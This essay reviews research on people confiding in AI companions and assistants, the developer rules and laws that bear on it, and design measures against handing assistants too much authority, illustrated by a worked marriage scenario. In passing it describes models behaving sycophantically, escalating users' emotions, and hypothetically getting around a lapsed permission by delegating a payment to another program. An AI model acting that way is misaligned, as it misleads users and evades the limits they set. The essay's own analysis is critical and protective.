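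The reverse relationship was clearer. Each extra standard deviation of intensity in the first survey predicted 0.28 standard deviations more disclosure in the second. The intensity measure combined time spent, the number of chatbots used, emotional connection to them and their place in people's daily routine. So people who already used chatbots intensively tended to confide in them more later, which is closer to what many users of general-purpose assistants describe than to the causal chain.

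A year is a long gap, though, because disclosure might deepen a relationship in the first few weeks and have no further effect. About half of the original sample had already been using Character.AI for more than a year when the study began. The sample also shrank by 63%, mostly because people had left the recruitment website. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but adjustment can only partly make up for the missing people.

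Zhang and colleagues also found that people who kept using chatbots or confiding in them had lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with others in person. The estimated effects were tiny, around −0.02. The second survey measured current chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show that chatbots replaced human company. Someone whose friends have moved away might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more.

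Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes another year-long study, this one of adults in four English-speaking countries. It suggests that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this companionship may then make them lonelier. For the woman with the failing marriage, this loop would matter most if it left her with nobody else to ask about the assistant's advice.

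### How companionship develops

The donated transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues read came from a project on how people grow attached to companions. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI. They asked about disclosure, including how much users revealed, how intimate it was and how honest they were. They also measured attachment and psychological dependence, such as a growing urge to use the companion.

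The researchers' model has four stages. People form an idea of what the AI is, begin to feel they have a social relationship with it, engage with it and confide in it, and finally become attached or dependent. They tested 840 versions of this path, each with a different combination of measures. Every version was statistically significant except those that used the emotional tone of people's disclosures.

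The high success rate is limited evidence because all the answers came from one questionnaire, and people who love their companion may rate almost everything about it highly. When the researchers swapped the two middle stages, only about half of the paths were still significant, which gives some support to their preferred order. But a survey taken at one time is a weak test of any order.

When the researchers considered the measures together, engagement consistently predicted attachment and dependence, while disclosure did not. This seems to be more evidence against the chain, but their definition of engagement includes the mutual disclosure of information, so holding engagement constant may remove some of the effect of confiding.

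In the second part of the project, 110 of these users talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot called Study Bot. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, remembered earlier sessions and had only brief instructions to be a companion and listen. From the third week, their ratings of Study Bot began to approach their ratings of their own companions, and those who saw their own companion in a certain way tended to see Study Bot similarly.

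If a few conversations with a bare chatbot can bring out the same attitudes as an established companion, much of the attachment must come from the users themselves, and a general-purpose assistant wouldn't need a name, a face or a backstory to become a confidant. But these participants already had companions, so the experiment cannot show how new users would react. By the third week they had also answered the same questions several times, and may have been repeating their usual answers.

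Hwang and colleagues use "dependence" to mean a need for the companion's presence. They did not measure whether people followed its advice or let it make decisions. Needing a companion might lead people to defer to it, but someone can badly miss a companion and still not take its opinion of their marriage seriously.

### Replika against word games

Observational studies cannot separate the effects of a companion app from the reasons people seek one out. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) addressed this problem by randomly assigning 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Of the 183, 155 finished.

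Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or how people said the task affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika group had a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to than the group that played word games (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference disappeared by the end of the trial. Four weeks later, only 22% of the Replika group said they had kept doing their task, compared with 62% of the word-game group.

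These results count against the view that companion apps quickly hook ordinary people, but they are much weaker evidence about confiding. For security, the researchers had asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifiable, which excludes much of what the woman tells her assistant. The three-week trial's outcomes also did not include reliance on Replika's advice.

The trial was also fairly small, with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations and would often miss a smaller one. The participants had also joined a paid study instead of seeking out a companion. People who download Replika because they have nobody to talk to may respond differently, although participants who were more psychologically vulnerable at the start did not report larger effects on their social lives.

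People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships. Participants were not randomly assigned to see it as humanlike, so a pleasant experience may have made Replika seem more human, rather than the other way round.

Other trials that Guingrich and Graziano describe gave mixed results. In one, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and they came to like it less and disclose less to it. Mitsuku predates today's language models, so boredom with its replies may explain the decline. In a later five-week study, people encouraged to use modern chatbots for social and emotional purposes became more attached to them but not more dependent on them. Like the month-long trial of relationship-seeking models, this result suggests that feeling close to an AI and relying on it can change separately.

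### When a companion changes

Updates offer a different kind of evidence, because a company can change a companion overnight while its users stay the same. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined two such changes. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which users found colder.

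The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. In the 30 days after each update, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also used mental health terms such as "depressed".

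The reaction to GPT-5 shows that people also become attached to a general-purpose assistant. It is unclear how many do, because people who post on these forums are probably heavier users than most. Some of the anger may also have been about losing a paid feature. The researchers counted words in posts and did not assess anyone's health.

A model update matters for delegation even if nobody grieves for the old model. Suppose the woman has learned over several months which of her assistant's suggestions to trust. What she learned about the old model may be a poor guide to its replacement. But the name, the app and the record of what she confided would all be the same, so she could easily trust the new model's suggestions as she did the old one's.

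Attachment can also make people resist an improvement. According to Boles, the GPT-5 update reportedly made ChatGPT less sycophantic and less warm. Some users who missed the old model may therefore have been missing an adviser that agreed with them too readily.

### Attachment, addiction and benefits

Researchers disagree about whether people become attached or addicted to companion chatbots in a way that goes beyond normal technology use. Guingrich and Graziano cite evidence on both sides. They predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than word games, and their follow-up survey supported this prediction.

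Details of the other companion studies give the sceptics some support. Only one of Nguyen and colleagues' 114 transcripts had a user who reported struggling to stop and repeatedly coming back, and only five had a user who felt less need to talk to other people. Both figures could be too low, because compulsive use is hard to see in a transcript. Hwang and colleagues measured withdrawal partly by asking whether people could imagine becoming restless without their companion, which is much weaker evidence than observing what happens when they lose it. The Reddit posts come closer to that because they show distress after an actual loss, but people can be distressed about losing something they weren't addicted to.

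The dispute over addiction matters less for delegation than it might seem, because evidence that users aren't addicted to a companion is only weak evidence that they don't defer to it. The man who asked Psychologist whether to contact a girl did not need to be addicted to it, and someone can accept a companion's judgment that a relationship is over after a single conversation.

Many users also say that companions help them. Zhang and colleagues' participants described emotional support, less loneliness and better moods, although some reported overuse, dependence and withdrawal from other people. More intensive use of Character.AI was associated with higher wellbeing overall. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can bring "a sense of security and support" that makes people more resilient. However, Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*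 warns users not to assume that what feels good now will help in the long run, and says the effects depend heavily on context.

The same companion can both help and harm a user. One user in Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts treated a character called Alaric as a romantic partner and told it that it had helped keep them alive. Alaric had also encouraged them to see a doctor if their health got worse. In other messages, the user felt guilty about not spending enough time with Alaric and worried that it no longer cared whether they came back.

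## Designing assistants that people can confide in without handing over too much

Researchers and developers have suggested many ways to let people confide in an assistant without giving it too much authority. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on people who first confided in an assistant and then chose what it could do for them. The evidence comes from related tasks, such as answering medical questions with an AI's help or clicking through a browser's security warning.

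| Measure | Link it acts on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth without claims of feeling | Disclosure to closeness | Trials measured closeness and reliance |
| Candour about uncertainty | Closeness to reliance | An experiment measured agreement with medical answers |
| Asking for the user's own view first | Closeness to reliance | An experiment measured overreliance in choices about food |
| Limits on what emotional history can affect | Closeness to reliance | Trials tested memory, but not limits on it |
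| Narrow, expiring permissions | Reliance to delegation | Only proposed |
| Fresh confirmation of costly acts | Reliance to delegation | Field data on browser warnings |
| A delay after acute distress | Reliance to delegation | Only proposed |
| Monitoring for recurring patterns | All links | Researchers tested detectors, but not what to do next |
| Training on later outcomes | All links, through the assistant's replies | Only proposed |

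### Rules that developers have published

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models take more consequential actions than before and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Two of the five values in OpenAI's Model Spec bear directly on delegation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means improving people's ability to understand their situation, make their own decisions and act on them. Care includes considering everyone the model's work affects, which in the marriage case means the husband and the sister as well as the woman. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so these values describe its aims rather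 than ChatGPT's current behavior.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI passage about a situation close to the woman's, in which a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Under this rule, an assistant that expects the woman to regret a message can tell her so, but it can't quietly soften the wording or fail to send it.

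Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The woman's case is difficult because she might equally regret sending the message or staying silent for another month.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not encourage people to depend on it when this isn't in their real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support.

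This standard is close to the second half of the definition of excessive delegation, but it is hard to apply during a conversation because the assistant has to guess what the woman would endorse. Its best evidence is what she has said while frightened and short of sleep. OpenAI's rule against acting on such predictions is a sensible limit on Anthropic's standard, because an assistant can ask her instead.

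Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 and opened it to public consultation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft focuses on human control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and should guide model development from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

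Human control of this kind doesn't prevent excessive delegation. The woman has full control of her assistant when it moves her savings, since it does what she asked and would stop if she told it to, but she may have been wrong to ask.

### Warmth without a claimed bond

An assistant can respond kindly to fear without claiming to share it. It can tell a user who hasn't been sleeping, "Three nights without sleep would wear anyone down," which is warm and is about the user. It would be false for the software to say, "I've been worrying about you all day." Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a set of guidelines for product designers, says not to suggest that an AI has emotions or social bonds. It also warns that sycophantic language creates false familiarity and inflates trust.

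Leaving out such claims would probably reduce attachment more than reliance. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, relationship-seeking replies raised people's sense of connection much more than their reliance. The trial did not measure delegation. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) say in *Dehumanizing Machines* that interventions that make a model's text less human-like are understudied.

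Developers can also stop an assistant from making people more upset. Before their trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and noticed that their model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. They rewrote its instructions and ran further internal pilots to check that this had fixed the problem. Because they gave every group the new instructions, the main trial can't show whether the change affected how much people relied on the advice.

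OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model. The updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and new benchmarks covered emotional reliance as well as distress. These benchmarks score what the model writes, so a model could pass them while its users kept handing it decisions, even if it never encouraged them to.

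A colder assistant could harm someone who has nobody else to talk to. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of users who faced the shutdown of a companion app called Soulmate. Some of them reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. If an assistant suddenly turned formal when the woman mentioned her fear of living alone, she might feel a smaller version of the same loss. She might also stop telling it facts it needs to advise her.

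OpenAI has removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec, including items that told the model to be warm and to love humanity. Mowshowitz thinks this is a mistake because loving humanity is more than a matter of style. OpenAI now expects tone to follow the user's preferences. This protects people who want warmth, but it also makes it easier for users who ask the assistant to act like a partner to pressure it into changing what it says about itself.

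On present evidence, the best approach is for assistants to express sympathy without claiming to have feelings. Researchers disagree about how much warmth itself makes models less accurate, but nothing in that dispute suggests that a kind reply has to include an invented emotion. Referring people elsewhere also needs care. "Talk to a friend" is useless advice to someone who has none, and it can sound like a dismissal. Asking whether anyone else knows what is happening keeps the conversation open and gives the assistant something specific to work with.

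### Uncertainty and the user's own view

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. The experiment tested how much people relied on the AI for questions that have right answers.

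Evidence from conversations outside the laboratory is less encouraging. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to an assistant. In about three-quarters of them, the assistant had made a claim or recommendation that the user could check. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases. Of the features the researchers examined, only expressions of uncertainty were detectably more associated overall with asking for support than with disputing the answer, and the difference was small.

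The study is observational, so the uncertain answers may have been to harder questions. It also records only what users typed next, so someone who called a lawyer and then kept chatting would count as having accepted the answer.

About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. If an assistant tells the woman that "experts recommend a trial separation", she has a reason to believe the advice but no way to check it. Asking "are you sure?" doesn't help much, because she is asking the same system that made the claim.

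Her assistant's answers are also uncertain for different reasons than a medical search engine's. It has only her account of the marriage, so it can't tell what her husband's silence means, and it may not have enough information to determine whether the law treats the savings as jointly owned. "I could be wrong" is so vague that she could reasonably ignore it. It would be more useful for the assistant to name the missing fact and the person who knows it.

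Another approach is for the assistant to ask for the user's view before giving its own. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, making people think about a question before they see or accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier with an AI's help. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice, some had to wait for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. Compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, these designs made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

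People liked the most effective designs least, and those who generally enjoy thinking hard benefited more than those who don't. Both results are bad news for the woman at midnight, who is tired, wants the matter settled, and can easily find another assistant that requires no effort from her.

When a decision depends on her values, the assistant can help by asking what she cares about. It might ask what she would want to be true a year from now, whether or not the marriage survives. They can then both compare the advice with her answer. If she says she mainly wants her husband to hear about the debt from her, a message that announces a separation and leaves out the debt is a poor fit, even if it is well written. Nobody seems to have tested this on personal decisions. She might also describe values she holds only on a bad night, so an assistant that keeps her answer should also keep its date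 and ask again.

It may also help if assistants give reasons for their advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. People apparently judge the reasons when they see them, but they can't if the assistant gives them a finished script without any.

Users can tire of an assistant's questions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new Spec with the previous version, notes that the Spec warns against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. When a request conflicts with a user's stated wish to build a skill, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off, then let the user choose between handing the task over and working on it together. GPT can ask one question before a serious decision without breaking that rule, but not give the user a questionnaire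 before every draft.

### What memory can carry into later advice

After six weeks, the assistant has recorded facts about the woman, such as the day the rent is due, and wishes she has stated, such as not wanting her sister to hear news second-hand. It has also recorded passing feelings ("I just want this over") and its own guesses, for instance that she has already decided to leave. The facts and wishes can improve later advice, but the feelings and guesses are more dangerous because the assistant might treat them as instructions.

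According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the memory rules in OpenAI's new Model Spec, GPT should not use or mention something merely because it is available. It should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. Preferences that it infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If a user types "I just want this over" in the third week, the assistant should therefore not treat it as permission for a message about separation in the sixth.

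The section also covers information leaking from one setting into another. KIberblick describes an example in which a user has told GPT that she is pregnant, and GPT must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. The same principle would keep the woman's debt out of a message to her sister. Revealing the debt would be worse than making a bad suggestion, which she could ignore, because she couldn't undo the disclosure.

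OpenAI also wants users never to have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation. A developer could meet that standard by having the assistant draft advice on important matters twice, once with the emotional history and once with only the relevant facts. If the advice to the woman was to move the money in the first draft and to see a lawyer in the second, the assistant would show her both and explain the difference. This would take more computing time, and some differences would be legitimate, since her fear of living alone is relevant to where she should live. But comparing the drafts would reveal cases where the history had mainly made the model more agreeable, as a short user description did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests.

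Limiting an assistant's memory would probably do little to reduce trust. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, memory didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot, and neither form of personalisation changed their general confidence in their own abilities or how much they regretted what they had shared. Regular use may matter more. After five days of conversations, participants rated it 0.74 points more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI, whichever version they had used. Those with a personalised chatbot ended up slightly less approving of seeking advice from chatbots in general than the others were.

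The arguments for limiting what an assistant remembers about a user's feelings concern privacy and the quality of advice. No experiment has compared an assistant that keeps those feelings out of its financial advice with one that doesn't.

### Permissions that run out

An assistant needs some form of permission to act on the woman's behalf, so limiting its permissions still protects her if every earlier measure fails. She might lose little even if she trusts it far too much.

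A narrow permission covers a particular act, such as sending one message with wording the user has read. An expiring permission ends on a fixed date unless the user renews it, and a revocable one ends whenever the user says so. Together, these limits prevent a choice made on one bad evening from staying in effect for the rest of the year. Administrators of computer systems have long restricted access in similar ways, but these limits are proposals, and nobody has shown that they reduce excessive delegation among people who confide in assistants.

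The threshold from the marriage example shows which limits help most. A good transfer gained 1 and a bad one lost 9, so delegating was worthwhile only if the assistant was right more than 90% of the time. Suppose the woman caps the transfer at a tenth of the amount, and gains and losses shrink in proportion. A good transfer now gains 0.1 and a bad one loses 0.9, so the threshold is still 90%. The cap reduces the loss from a mistake but doesn't make delegating worthwhile if it wasn't already.

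Making the transfer reversible lowers the threshold for delegating it. If she can undo it within a week and would notice two-thirds of the bad ones in time, the average loss from a bad decision falls from 9 to 3. The threshold drops to 3 / (1 + 3), or 0.75. An assistant that is right 80% of the time then brings an average gain of 0.2 instead of a loss of 1.0. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the original example. Developers who want people to delegate safely should therefore work on making actions reversible as well as on limiting them. Messages are harder to undo, because a husband who has read one may remember it after it is deleted.

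A limit is useful only if the assistant respects its purpose. Mowshowitz notes that, under the new Spec, GPT should not get around a prohibition by delegating the act or doing it indirectly. If the woman's permission to use her bank account has lapsed, the assistant shouldn't ask another program to make the payment. Microsoft's draft requirement that a model fail the task rather than work around the rules would also forbid this.

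### Confirmation and delay

An assistant that asks again before a consequential action gives people a chance to notice a mistake. OpenAI's Spec includes several versions of this check. KIberblick describes an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first when the payee's bank details have changed. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user well beyond what the request implies, or affect other people more than social norms allow. A broad request in the first week to "help me sort things out" would not give the assistant permission to empty an account in the sixth week.

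However, OpenAI has moved its rule on side effects from the Spec's highest level, where nobody in a conversation can override it, to a level where users can switch it off with a clear instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may make little practical difference. The change gives the woman more freedom to run her own affairs, but it also lets her tell the assistant to stop asking when being asked would help her most.

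People often dismiss warnings without reading them, but how often seems to depend on the design. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million security warnings in two web browsers. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's, and fewer than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malicious sites. One possible reason for the gap between the browsers is that Firefox could remember an exception, which spared its users some repeated warnings. The comparison isn't an experiment, because people choose their own browser.

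Inattention can cancel the benefit of requiring approval. When the woman caught three in four of the assistant's bad decisions, checking brought an average gain of 0.35. If she catches a share *c* of them, the average result is 0.8 − 1.8(1 − *c*), which falls below zero if she catches fewer than about 56%. Thirty trivial prompts a day could easily bring her below that. It makes more sense to let the assistant file receipts without asking and save the prompts for acts that are expensive or can't be undone. Since "Proceed?" gives her nothing to check, a useful prompt would state the amount, the recipient and what she couldn't reverse.

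A delay is a stronger form of friction. If the woman asks the assistant to move her savings an hour after writing that she can't stop crying, it could prepare the transfer and ask her again in the morning. Let *q* be the chance that she would withdraw the request after a night's sleep, *L* the loss if a request she would have withdrawn goes ahead, and *W* the cost of waiting when she would not have withdrawn it. Waiting pays when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, or

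*q* > *W* / (*L* + *W*).

With *L* at 9 and *W* at 1, the delay is worthwhile if she has more than a 10% chance of changing her mind. But distress can be a sign of an urgent decision as well as a rash one. Suppose that her husband is violent and she needs the money to leave tonight. If that raises *W* to 20, the threshold rises to 20/29, or about 69%, and an assistant that held the transfer until morning could put her in danger.

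A few messages aren't enough for an assistant to tell these cases apart reliably, which is a strong reason to let the user override any delay. The assistant should also ask whether the user is safe before it suggests waiting, though a woman whose husband is reading over her shoulder may not answer honestly.

The paternalism objection is much weaker if the woman chose the delay herself. 日本時事新聞 describes an example from the Spec in which a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. It counts as a violation either to place the order at once, which ignores the earlier request, or to refuse flatly, which takes that request too far. GPT should ask whether the user is deliberately making an exception or would like to wait before deciding. On a calm afternoon, the woman could set a similar rule about money and late nights. The assistant would then hold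 her to her own judgement, and she could still make an exception.

No experiment on confiding has tested such delays. The closest evidence comes from Buçinca and colleagues' study, where people in one condition had to wait for the AI's suggestion, but that delay lasted seconds and preceded advice on ingredients rather than an act.

### Monitoring for patterns

A single request for help with a difficult message reveals little, since nearly everyone sometimes wants it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that companion apps should respond to recurring patterns and adjust the response to how far a pattern has gone. They point out that most safety tests judge one reply at a time. Fifty supportive replies might each be harmless but together encourage someone to withdraw from other people.

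Waiting for a pattern also prevents many false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages and catches 93% of those in which a user hands over an important judgement. Someone who sends 100 ordinary messages a month has an 87% chance of at least one false flag. A rule that requires six flags in a month would catch only about 1.5% of such people, but about 97% of those who defer in one message out of ten. (The figures are illustrative and assume that errors are independent, whereas one person's turn of phrase might fool the detector again and again.)

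Even this rule would often be wrong. If one user in 100 defers that much, only about 39% of the people it identifies would actually do so. That would justify a mild response, such as asking the woman whether she would like to write the next message herself, but not locking her out or alerting somebody else.

Monitoring could also take away the privacy that made people willing to talk. In Gratch and colleagues' experiment, people who thought a hidden human was listening were more afraid of being judged and showed less sadness. If the woman learned that the company was scoring her conversations for signs of weakness, she might confide less or move to an app without monitoring.

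Developers can reduce this privacy risk but not eliminate it. Nguyen and colleagues ran their detectors on models under their own control and sent no transcripts to outside companies. An assistant could run a detector on the user's own phone, keep a tally but not the passages it counted, and show the result only to the user. A developer that never sees the tally would have more difficulty improving the detector, and the user's partner might still see the tally if they have access to the phone.

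To monitor delegation, developers may not need to read users' intimate conversations. A log of permissions would show that a user who used to open every draft now approves them within two seconds, or has raised the spending limit three times in a month. Such a log reveals less than six weeks of conversation about a marriage, and it records the behaviour that matters. It can't show whether the user has good reason to trust the assistant more, because users would also approve drafts faster if the assistant had improved.

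### Training on later judgements

Most measures limit the damage from an assistant that people trust too much. Developers could also change what they train the assistant to do. They could ask users weeks later whether its help was good, and reward the replies those users still endorse.

A later judgement is a noisy signal, since the husband's reaction depends on far more than the wording of a message. If 60% of users stood by the help they received from one version of an assistant and 65% did so for a better version, developers would need about 1,470 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one user in ten replied to the follow-up, developers would have to contact about 14,700 people per version.

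The people who reply to a request for follow-up ratings would also differ from those who don't. Someone who regrets a message may have deleted the app. Someone who still believes something false that the assistant told her may be delighted with the assistant, as some users in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations seemed to be. Follow-up ratings can correct for pleasure that fades within a week, but not for a mistake that the person never discovers. For practical tasks, developers could check outcomes directly, such as whether a payment bounced.

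OpenAI says it has been exploring new training methods to help models learn the Spec's values, and has promised to share results later. It is unclear whether any of these methods uses delayed judgements.

### The law on companion chatbots

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

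New York's law has applied since November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a way to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also tell users of any age that the system is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues.

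Draft rules that China's internet regulator published for comment in December 2025 would require providers of human-like AI services to watch for extreme emotions and signs of dependence in users, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user threatens suicide. The rules would also ban providers from using manipulation or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions.

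That ban comes closest to addressing delegation, but it concerns how a service influences a decision, not how much authority a user hands over. Neither American law restricts what an assistant can do for someone who has confided in it or requires the assistant to ask before sending a message or moving money.

The reminders would do little for the woman, who has always known that her assistant is a machine and told it about the debt partly for that reason. Her half-hour conversations each evening for six weeks would never reach a two- or three-hour limit. Both state laws also exclude some tools that companies offer only for work or customer service, so it may be unclear how they apply to a general-purpose assistant that people use for both work and emotional support.

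### The marriage case again

On the first evening, the woman tells the assistant about the debt she has hidden from her sister. It replies that carrying the secret alone sounds exhausting, and asks whether she wants to talk or to work out what to do. She wants to talk. The assistant doesn't claim to be hurt on her behalf or to understand her better than other people do. When she asks who can see the conversation, it tells her what the company stores instead of promising that the secret is safe.

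In the third week she writes that she hasn't slept for days and that her husband's silence proves he is leaving. The assistant says that the silence must be frightening, then adds that it has heard only her account and that he might also be ashamed, angry or tired. When it asks whether he has said anything about leaving, she says he hasn't. It declines to estimate the chance that he will leave, because it has no basis for a number, and asks whether anyone else knows how little she is sleeping.

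A week later she asks whether she should bring up separation. Before answering, the assistant asks what she would most want to be true in a year. She says she wants to stop hiding things, whether or not they stay together. The assistant suggests that telling him about the debt may need to come first, gives its reasons, and says what would change its mind. With her agreement, it saves the wish and the date. It doesn't record that she has decided to leave. That afternoon she also sets a rule that if she asks for anything involving money after ten at night, the assistant should check with her again in the morning.

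At 11.40 one night in the sixth week, she asks the assistant to write and send a message to her husband, tell her sister, and move her share of the savings into a new account. She adds that she can't bear another day of this. The assistant first asks whether she is safe at home tonight. She says she is, and they have only been avoiding each other.

The assistant drafts the message to her husband and shows her the full text. It points out that he might read it at work, and that the draft announces a separation without mentioning the debt, although she had said she wanted to stop hiding things. It recommends waiting until morning but doesn't refuse to send it. She changes two sentences, then decides to wait. If she had read the text and still told the assistant to send it, it would have done so, because what she tells her husband about their marriage is her decision.

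The assistant offers the woman notes for a phone call to her sister, since she has said that her sister hates hearing news second-hand. It leaves the debt out of the notes and tells the woman so, so that she can put it back in if she wants.

The assistant does not move the money that night. It reminds her of her own rule and asks whether this is a deliberate exception. It also says that it doesn't know what "her share" is, that the rent leaves the joint account on the first of the month, and that a large transfer before a separation could cause legal trouble. To go ahead anyway, she has to give an amount and confirm it on a screen that names both accounts. She leaves it until morning. If she had answered the question by saying she was afraid of him, the assistant would have dropped the late-night rule, put her in touch with a domestic violence service and helped her reach money quickly.

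The next day she asks a lawyer about the savings and then approves a smaller transfer, which she can reverse for a week. The permission covers that one payment and expires on Friday. She tells her husband about the debt in person and never sends the message.

Ten days later, tired of arguing with him by text, she asks the assistant to handle his messages from now on. It declines to take over the whole correspondence without limits, but offers either to draft replies for her to read or to answer routine questions about bills by itself until the end of the month. She chooses to let it answer the questions about bills.
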